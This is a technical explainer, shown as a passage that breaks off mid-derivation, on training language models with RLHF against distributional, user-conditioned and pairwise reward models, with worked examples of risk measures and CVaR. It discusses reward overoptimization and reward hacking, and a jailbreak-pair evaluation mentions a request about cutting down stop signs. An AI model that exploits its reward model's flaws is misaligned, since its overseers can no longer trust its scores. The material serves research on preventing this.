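# Training language models against distributional, user-conditioned and pairwise reward models

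## How a policy is trained against a scalar reward, and what changes when the reward is not a scalar

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Pre-training on a large corpus makes it fluent, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to respond to instructions. RLHF usually comes after these two stages. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers with higher reward.

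The standard reward model returns one number for a prompt and a response. Other reward models return a probability distribution over rewards, a reward that depends on the user, or the probability that one response beats another. Methods that train against these outputs reuse most of the standard training process, but each requires developers to make a decision they don't need to make when the reward is a single number.

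### From comparisons to a reward

The data is a set of preference pairs. Each record contains a prompt x, a response y_w that a rater preferred (w for "win") and a response y_l that the rater rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology and a reasonable explanation, while the rejected one suggests telling the professor that the student was busy.

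The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, which is ordinary binary classification. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number.

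The formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so its predictions stay the same if the reward is shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward of 3 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a reward of 3 on another.

The model also treats disagreement between raters as random noise. In one derivation, given in the tutorial, a rater perceives each response's reward plus some noise and picks the response with the larger sum. The noise follows the same standard Gumbel distribution for every response. A response that half the raters love and half detest can therefore get the same reward as one that everybody finds passable.

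### The objective and its optimum

With the reward model fixed, the training step looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Both expectations are taken over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and the weight β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

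This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum.

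If three possible responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, their optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 at β = 1, and about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 at β = 0.5. Two consequences of the formula matter for the other kinds of reward. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so at a fixed β the scale of the reward changes the optimal policy.

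The formula doesn't directly give a trained model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate. In practice, training works by sampling responses and improving the policy in small steps.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Write R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for the reward after the KL penalty. Its expectation is the objective above. For one prompt, with x dropped from the notation, and with R held fixed for the moment, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

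∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

The sums run over all responses, and the middle step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The last expression is an average over the policy's own samples, so a computer can estimate it: sample a response, score it, and shift the parameters in the direction that makes the response more likely, in proportion to its score. This is the REINFORCE estimator. (R contains π too, and differentiating that part adds −β E[∇log π(y)], which is zero for the reason given next.)

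The estimate is noisy. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 10 and 11, REINFORCE pushes up whichever one it happens to sample, and only over many samples does the better response gain on the other. Subtracting a baseline b of 10.5 turns the scores into −0.5 and +0.5, and now every sample moves the policy in the right direction. The difference R − b is the advantage. Subtracting b costs nothing in expectation as long as b does not depend on the sampled response:

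E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0.

The baseline may depend on the prompt, a user profile, or other independently drawn samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same identity for any baseline that depends only on the state before the action.

If b depends on y, it can't move outside the sum, so the proof fails. The remaining term, Σ b(y) ∇π(y), is the gradient of the expected baseline, and subtracting it means that training maximizes E[R − b] instead of E[R]. A baseline that grew with the length of a response would push the policy toward shorter responses. If b equaled R, the policy would never change.

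### PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early RLHF. It treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. A learned critic uses the prompt and the tokens so far to predict the remaining reward, and that prediction serves as the baseline. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, so the policy drifts from the copy that produced them. To limit the drift, PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once this ratio rises above 1 + ε if the token's advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if it is negative.

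This setup keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the setup is unnecessary when training starts from a good language model. In their runs, clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did not meaningfully affect learning.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), proposed for this setting, treats the whole response as one action and has no critic. It samples K responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the mean reward of the other K − 1. Since the samples are independent, the baseline satisfies the condition above.

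Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also replaces the critic with a group of responses, but it keeps PPO's clipping and normally puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward. Its baseline is the mean of all K rewards, including the response's own. This makes the baseline depend on the response, but for ordinary rewards that is harmless because it only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, which amounts to a smaller step size. With K = 4 and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, RLOO gives the advantages 1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3, while subtracting the full mean gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is a more substantial change, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses scored nearly alike, and some variants leave it out.

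The group baseline is no longer harmless when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as it does when developers reward diversity or score sampled responses by comparing them with each other. Changing one response then changes its groupmates' rewards, and therefore its own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting update for a group of K responses. The update follows the gradient of a response's own expected reward minus 1/(K − 1) times the total expected reward of its groupmates, so a response gains by lowering the others' rewards. The gradient of the group's average reward would give the groupmates' total a weight of +1. With K = 2, a bonus for being different is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction. When Gao, Shi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter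 model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions, GRPO with two samples per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes another route and drops both the sampling and the separate reward model. Solving the optimum for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference of two rewards appears, so the intractable Z(x) cancels, and the policy itself can be fitted to the preference pairs by minimizing

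−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that DPO belongs to a family of losses on fixed pairs. Replacing its logistic loss with a squared loss gives IPO, and using a hinge loss gives SLiC. They also find that the regularization from these losses generally differs from the KL penalty, because it depends on responses in the dataset rather than the policy's own samples.

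An example in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues shows this gap. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, although nobody has rated the third response. The KL-regularized objective excludes that policy. This toy case is extreme, but it explains why dataset coverage matters so much more for DPO than for methods that sample. The cancellation of Z(x) also relies on the Bradley-Terry form, so a different type of reward needs a new derivation.

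### Three outputs that are not one number

The policy gradient multiplies ∇log π by a number, so if a reward model returns something else, its output must be converted to a number before the gradient can be computed.

| Reward model | Output | Missing choice | Number that enters the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | r(x, y) | none | r(x, y) |
| Distributional | p(r ∣ x, y) | a risk measure M | M applied to p(r ∣ x, y) |
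| User-conditioned | r(x, y, u) | a distribution of users | r(x, y, u) for a sampled user u, or its average over users |
| Pairwise | P(y beats y′ ∣ x) | a competitor y′, or a policy that supplies one | the win probability against that competitor |

Each of these choices can reverse the ranking of two responses, even when the reward model stays the same. Suppose response A has a certain reward of 1, and response B has a reward of 3 or −0.5 with equal probability. The mean is higher for B (1.25 against 1), but the average over the worst half of outcomes (CVaR at 50%) is higher for A (1 against −0.5).

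Suppose a user-conditioned reward model scores response A at 2 for novices and 0 for experts, and response B at 0.8 for both. If half the users are novices, A's average reward is 1, which is higher than B's. If 30% are novices, A's average falls to 0.6, which is lower than B's. The effect of this shift depends on whether the policy receives the user context u along with the prompt. If it does, it can have a separate optimum for each user, and the mix of users mainly affects how training effort is divided among them. Without u, the policy must use the same response distribution for everybody. The optimal distribution is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) times the exponential of the average reward divided by β, so it depends directly on the mix of users.

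With a pairwise preference model, which of two responses gets the higher reward can depend on the competitor they are compared against. Response A might beat one competitor 90% of the time and response B beat it 70% of the time, while against another competitor A wins 40% of the time and B wins 60%. The competitor also has to be chosen when the reward comes from a judge, a language model that compares two responses. If the competitor is a fixed response, called an anchor, the win probability is an ordinary scalar reward and everything above applies unchanged. If the competitor comes from a policy that is itself changing, the reward changes during training. The method the tutorial describes for this case searches for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the competitors are the other responses in the group, the baseline problem from GRPO returns.

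Scalar rewards avoid these choices by assuming that they don't affect how responses are ranked. A distribution concentrated on one value has the same mean, quantiles and CVaR. A reward that ignores the user has the same average for every mix of users. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher reward has a higher win probability against every competitor, so the choice of competitor changes the size of the differences between responses but not their order. Tang and colleagues make a related point that the standard objective of maximizing a scalar assumes all responses can be put in a single ranking, which fails, for example, when preferences are cyclic.

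### Overoptimization and the gold reward

Every reward model, whatever its output, is an imperfect measure of what people want, and training will push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the word more narrowly, only for the regime where true quality strictly falls as the score rises.

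Observing overoptimization requires a measure of true quality, and asking people at every stage of training costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

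The setup measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people. Using a scalar gold reward to test policies trained on non-scalar rewards adds another problem, because the scalar already fixes the choice in the table above. A policy that gives up some average quality to avoid its worst responses gets a lower average gold reward, even when training worked as intended. A fair test must also score that policy on its worst responses. Similarly, a test of a user-conditioned policy must specify a mix of users, and a test of a policy trained on a pairwise reward must specify a competitor.

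## Turning a distribution of rewards into one number per response

A risk measure is a rule that reduces a response's reward distribution to one number. That number is an ordinary scalar reward, so PPO, RLOO or GRPO can train on it unchanged. The difficult part is choosing the risk measure, because a distribution can be wide for several reasons, and a measure that suits one cause can do harm when the cause is different.

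### What the spread means

The reward model may have been trained on few comparisons like this one, so a slightly different training run could have produced a quite different score. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. Developers often estimate it with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained with the same data and hyperparameters gave widely varying scores to one response.

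Some variation of this kind may be harmless, since two Bradley-Terry models can agree on every comparison while their scores differ by a constant on each prompt. It makes sense to align the members before treating their differences as uncertainty, for instance by subtracting each member's score for a common response to the prompt. Otherwise, the minimum over the ensemble may just follow whichever member has the lowest offset for that prompt.

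Raters make mistakes, and the same person might choose differently tomorrow. Users can also disagree because they want different things. This noise and disagreement are both aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the developer collects.

A cautious rule is easiest to justify when the spread in rewards comes from the reward model's ignorance, because training pushes the policy toward overrated responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two responses, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but far more uncertainty. RLHF and DPO both favor the uncertain response because they treat the estimate as exact, although the other is the more reasonable choice. When the spread comes from rater noise, the mean is usually the right summary, and penalizing spread would lower the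 scores of responses merely because they are hard to judge. When the spread comes from disagreement between people, a cautious rule gives more weight to those a response serves worst. The developer may want this, but it is a decision about whose interests count, not a correction for error.

An ensemble of distributional models can separate ignorance from noise and annotator disagreement. The variance of the members' means estimates ignorance, and the average of their variances estimates the other two together. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement separately and discounts the reward for both, but its tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators, not language models.

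### Pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a scalar reward model learns when raters disagree. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion in the labeling instructions. In context z, response y has utility u(y, z), and a rater picks the response with the higher utility. The pooled data contain only p(y, y′), the share of contexts in which y beats y′, with ties counting as half.

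Suppose data are unlimited, the reward model can represent any function, and raters see every pair equally often. Then the fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule that in this setting is a response's average win probability against all responses in the pool. The proof is short if we leave out regularization. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

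Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ p(y, y′),

where both sums run over all responses y′, and y itself adds ½ to each side. The right side is the Borda count times the size of the pool. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A ranks first because it wins 60% of comparisons. If C is added, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although the raters' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

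The Borda count also measures only how often a response wins, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. High-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income. Mentioning the grant has a utility of 9 for them and 10 for low-income users, while leaving it out has a utility of 10 for high-income users and 0 for low-income users. Mentioning it has the higher average utility (9.2 against 8), but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to do that.

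Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one response to the other. The Borda ranking does match the average-utility ranking if hidden context only adds noise to each response's average utility, and that noise is independent and has the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Scalar reward models can therefore handle ordinary rater noise much better than groups of users who want different things. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, a problem familiar from voting theory.

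### Lower quantiles against jailbreaks

Distributional preference learning (DPL) replaces the single utility with a distribution. One version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and predicts that y beats y′ with probability

Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced utility values. In both cases training maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices.

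Comparisons can reveal the spread of a response's utility. In the normal version, a large s pulls all of a response's win probabilities toward 50%, so a response that often loses to weak competitors and often beats strong ones will get a wide distribution. The inference is indirect, though, because the formula draws the two utilities independently, while a real rater judges both responses in the same context.

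Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the criterion for each comparison, so the criterion is hidden context. DPL detected this hidden context. In the version that models utility as a normal distribution, the response itself explained 0.89 of the variance in utility on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined data.

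They then took prompts designed to jailbreak a chatbot, or trick it into giving harmful help, and paired a safe response with a jailbroken one for each prompt. The jailbreak rate below is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the jailbroken response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with raters on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The cautious variants score each response by its 0.01-quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below.

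| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 0.01-quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 0.01-quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

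One prompt asks for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The normal DPL model gives the jailbroken answer a higher mean than the refusal. It also gives that answer a higher variance, because the two criteria conflict, so the answer's low quantile is below the refusal's.

The improvement comes entirely from using the quantile as the score. With the mean, both DPL models prefer jailbroken responses more often than the standard model does. The experiment only compares scores on existing pairs of responses and doesn't train a policy on the quantile. A policy trained that way might raise its 0.01-quantile by becoming bland, which this test wouldn't detect. With a quantile this low, a little over 1% of raters can also give a response a low score regardless of what the others think. That seems fine when they object to real harm, but less so when they dislike its tone.

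### Rules for reducing a distribution to a number

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give response A a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. All ten give response B a score of 1.2, so every rule below assigns 1.2 to B. If we treat the ten scores as the whole distribution, A's mean is 1.4 and its variance is 1.44.

| Rule | Definition | A's reward | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over the distribution | 1.4 | A |
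| Quantile at 25% | Smallest value with at least 25% of the probability at or below it | 2 | A |
| Quantile at 10% | The same with 10% | −1 | B |
| CVaR at 50% | Average over the worst half | 0.8 | B |
| Minimum | Lowest value | −1 | B |
| Mean minus λ times variance, λ = 0.1 | μ − λσ² | 1.26 | A |
| The same, λ = 0.5 | μ − λσ² | 0.68 | B |
| Entropic risk, β = 5 | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | 1.24 | A |
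| The same, β = 1 | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | 0.43 | B |

A quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are, and it can jump when the ensemble has few members. For example, moving from the 25% quantile to the 10% quantile takes A from 2 to −1. CVaR changes more smoothly because it averages the whole tail. The minimum depends on a single member, so one broken model can corrupt the reward. The variance penalty grows with surprisingly high scores as well as surprisingly low ones, since both raise the variance.

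For models fitted only to comparisons, ranking responses by a quantile has the advantage that the ranking doesn't depend on how the utility values are spaced. Categorical DPL's loss depends only on which of two utilities is larger, so any order-preserving change to the utility scale would fit the data equally well. Such a change never affects which of two responses has the higher quantile, but it can change their ranking by mean, variance penalty, CVaR or entropic risk. Rankings under those rules therefore depend partly on the choice to space the values evenly.

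*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this kind of caution without training the language model. It samples N responses, subtracts λ times an uncertainty estimate from each response's reward, and picks the response with the highest result.

### Deriving entropic risk

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the entropic rule by imagining an adversary. The developer believes that the reward of a response has distribution p. The adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The response's reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

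minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p).

To solve this, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C. Substituting log p = log Q* + r/β + log C into the KL term gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at Q = Q*, leaving −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], the entropic risk. The argument is the same as for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed.

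Q* shifts probability toward low rewards. For response A, the two dissenting members have 20% of the weight under p, but about 31% under Q* at β = 5 and 83% at β = 1. As β grows, the penalty for moving away from p increases, so Q* stays close to p and the entropic value approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward zero, Q* puts almost all the weight on the member with the lowest reward, and the value approaches the minimum. In the example, the choice between A and B changes at a β of about 4.1.

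Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ = E[(r − μ)³] is negative when the low tail is the longer one. If the rewards are normally distributed, everything after the second term vanishes and the entropic value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). So the variance penalty is entropic risk for a normal distribution, with λ = 1/(2β). This puts the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, which Coste and colleagues had tried on ensembles with a gold reward as the judge, into a single family.

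For other distributions, the approximation can be very inaccurate. At β = 1, the variance formula gives A a value of 0.68, which is too high because the formula doesn't account for the long lower tail. The entropic value is 0.43. At β = 0.1, the formula gives −5.8, far below the most critical member's score, while the entropic value is about −0.84 and cannot fall below −1.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which removes a hyperparameter. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two weights play distinct roles. The KL weight controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy, while the adversary's weight controls how wrong the reward model is assumed to be. A developer who lowers the shared β to let the policy move further therefore also makes the reward more pessimistic. That might be sensible, since a policy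 that moves further will produce less familiar responses, but the derivation doesn't require it. The paper reports no training run, so there is no evidence yet that λ = 1/(2β) works better than a tuned value.

### The optimistic branch

The same paper derives a second formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. In this formula, uncertainty raises the reward. The derivation uses an event O, "this response is optimal", which has probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is 0. If r is uncertain, the probability of O is the average E[exp(r/β)]. Taking the reference policy as the prior and conditioning on O gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) E[exp(r/β)]. This is the standard optimum for the reward β log E[exp(r/β)].

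The signs differ because the adversary makes low rewards more likely, while conditioning on success makes high rewards more likely. For a normal distribution, the optimistic value is μ + σ²/(2β). Response A has an optimistic value of 1.79 at β = 1, compared with a mean of 1.4 and a pessimistic value of 0.43.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version Bayesian-optimal under its assumptions when robustness isn't a concern, but this claim depends heavily on those assumptions. The usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the developer's uncertainty replaces r with its mean. Optimism appears only because the derivation averages exp(r/β) instead of r. Optimism is the wrong choice for a developer worried about overoptimization, because it favors the responses whose scores are least certain.

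### A quantile reward model in training

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, went further and trained a policy. The reward model builds on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that was already a Bradley-Terry reward model. Dorka used datasets with absolute ratings to fit linear models on this model's features for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. Each attribute has 19 linear models, one for each quantile from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%.

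Quantile regression penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the quantile at level τ, the loss per unit of error is τ when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.05, overestimates are penalized 19 times as heavily as underestimates, so the best prediction is one that only 5% of ratings fall below.

A small gating network then assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt. The final quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level. This is different from mixing the distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture. If one attribute is certainly 1, another is certainly 0 and both have equal weight, a mixture would be half 0 and half 1, whereas the averaged quantiles all equal 0.5. The final spread therefore reflects uncertainty within the attributes but not conflict between them, which was the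 signal DPL used against jailbreaks.

Using the mean of its distribution as the reward, the model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses, which was a good score at the time. ArmoRM, a similar model with one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen features scored 83.6.

For training, Dorka replaced the mean with the utility E[−exp(−λr)], computed by averaging over the quantiles. This ranks individual responses exactly as entropic risk does at β = 1/λ, but the gaps between their scores differ. At λ = 1, raising a reward that has no uncertainty from −1 to 0 adds 1.72 to the utility, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The policy therefore learns mostly from its bad responses. Averaging this utility over the policy's samples also penalizes variation in reward between responses, which is a different risk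 from uncertainty about the reward of any one response.

The experiment compared two policies trained from Llama-3 8B with RLOO, using HH-RLHF prompts and two responses per prompt. One policy received the mean of the distribution as its reward, and the other received the risk-aware utility. The risk-aware policy had about the same expected reward but higher values at every low quantile shown, from 5% to 25%.

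Dorka evaluated both cases with the paper's own reward model. The result shows that RLOO can optimize the risk-aware reward without losing expected reward, according to that model. Dorka concludes that the policy produces fewer extremely poor responses, but confirming this would require human raters or an independent evaluator. If the reward model underestimates the risk of some type of response, its quantiles will understate that risk in both training and evaluation.

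### Small ensembles and calibration

An ensemble of five or ten models gives only a rough estimate of a distribution, and an even rougher one of its tail. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance with K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five members and 47% for ten. The choice of denominator also matters at this size. Treating A's ten scores as a sample and dividing by 9 instead of 10 raises the variance from 1.44 to 1.6 and lowers the penalized reward at β = 1 from 0.68 to 0.60.

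Estimating the entropic value directly from the members' scores gives a result that is too high on average, because a small ensemble often misses the low tail. Suppose 20% of all the reward models that training could produce would score A at −1. An ensemble of five would contain none of them about a third of the time, and A's reward would then look like 2 with no uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, since higher-order terms are even harder to estimate. That formula gave −5.8 in the example above, so it would be wise to raise any result below the lowest member's score to that score.

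Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward model ensembles for RLHF and found that adding members doesn't fix errors that all the members share. One alternative to an ensemble is a Bayesian last layer, which puts a normal distribution over the weights of the reward model's final layer and produces a mean and a variance in one forward pass. This avoids the sampling error that comes from using a limited number of members, but it depends on the variance being accurate.

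That requirement is calibration. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets the goal of matching a reward model's predicted preference probabilities and confidence bounds to the true preference probabilities. Ordinary training data make this harder than necessary because a 51% to 49% preference among raters can get the same label as a 99% to 1% preference. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping the graded preferences and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

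Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, calibrate after training instead. Their model also predicts quantiles, which divide the reward scale into intervals. For each held-out rating, they take the narrowest single interval, then the narrowest block of two neighboring intervals, and so on, and record how many intervals the block needs to cover the rating. They then pick the block size that covers about 90% of these ratings. They measure a new response's uncertainty by the width of its narrowest block of that size.

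In tests, the narrow intervals picked out the more reliable predictions. On the HelpSteer dataset, the model explained 54% of the variance in ratings among the half of responses with the narrowest intervals. The best competing methods reached 53% on the half with their most confident predictions, a deep ensemble reached 40%, and a plain model on random halves reached 36%. These results measure how well interval width ranks responses by the reliability of their predictions, but they don't show whether a 90% interval contains 90% of ratings.

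The coverage guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This assumption fails during reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing, and it changes most when overoptimization is most likely. The reported experiments test only the reward model, although the paper's abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO. The limitations section leaves broader tests of online RLHF to future work.

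### Using the spread without lowering the reward

Pan and colleagues propose using the spread to shrink the advantage instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. They multiply the advantage of response i by S / (S + Nᵢ), where Nᵢ is a noise variance computed from the interval width and S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. A response with a narrow interval keeps nearly its full advantage, and one with a very wide interval has almost no effect on the update.

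The motivating example is a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. A bloated response gets a spurious reward of 20, which raises the group mean to 9. Under GRPO, the bloated response receives an advantage of +1.66, while a good response with a reward of 8 receives −0.15. Down-weighting removes most of the bloated response's influence, but the good response is still below the mean because down-weighting does not change the mean.

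Shrinking also discourages uncertain bad responses less than a penalty would. It moves every advantage toward zero, including negative ones, so training barely lowers the probability of a response that scores far below the mean but has a wide interval. Because the weight depends on the response, the group mean no longer drops out of the expected gradient as an ordinary baseline does, so the choice of baseline affects what the policy learns.

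Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use a reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses should tie. They argue that many reward gaps separate equally good responses and train the policy to optimize for irrelevant differences. When the prompt asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, the reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Their method runs the reward model several times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), estimates the variance of its scores, and uses it to group responses into clusters that share the same reward. On instruction following and mathematics, policies trained with the clustered rewards never did significantly worse than those trained with the raw scores and often did much better.

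## Training a policy for its worst responses rather than its average

A policy can produce terrible responses even when the reward model's scores have no uncertainty. Suppose a policy answers a prompt well 95% of the time, for a reward of 2, and harmfully 5% of the time, for a reward of −10. If both scores are certain, every risk measure in the previous section leaves them unchanged. The policy's average reward is 1.4, while a second policy that always gives a dull answer gets 1.2. Training on the average favors the first policy, although the worst 10% of its responses have an average reward of −4.

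This section concerns how reward varies across the responses a policy samples, not uncertainty about the reward of a single response. To account for uncertainty about a single response, it is enough to change its reward before computing the gradient. Variation across samples depends on the policy, so it changes during training. A fixed transformation of the reward, such as Dorka's exponential utility, can penalize this variation to some extent. Optimizing CVaR, here the average reward of the worst 10% of responses, requires a different gradient because whether a response falls in that 10% depends on what else the policy produces.

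Maximizing average reward and maximizing CVaR lead to different policies because the KL penalty, limited model capacity and finite training keep the policy from always giving the best response, which would maximize both.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Let R be a response's reward after the KL penalty, and let α be the risk level, the fraction of outcomes that counts as the tail. CVaR can be written as a maximization over a threshold q:

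CVaR_α = maximum over q of q − (1/α) E[max(q − R, 0)].

For continuous rewards, the derivative with respect to q is 1 − P(R ≤ q)/α. It is zero when a fraction α of the rewards lies below q, so the best q is the α-quantile. Substituting that value gives E[R | R ≤ q], the average of the lowest fraction α of rewards.

Now change the policy slightly. The quantile moves too, but q is already at its maximum, so its movement has no first-order effect. Holding R fixed as before, this leaves

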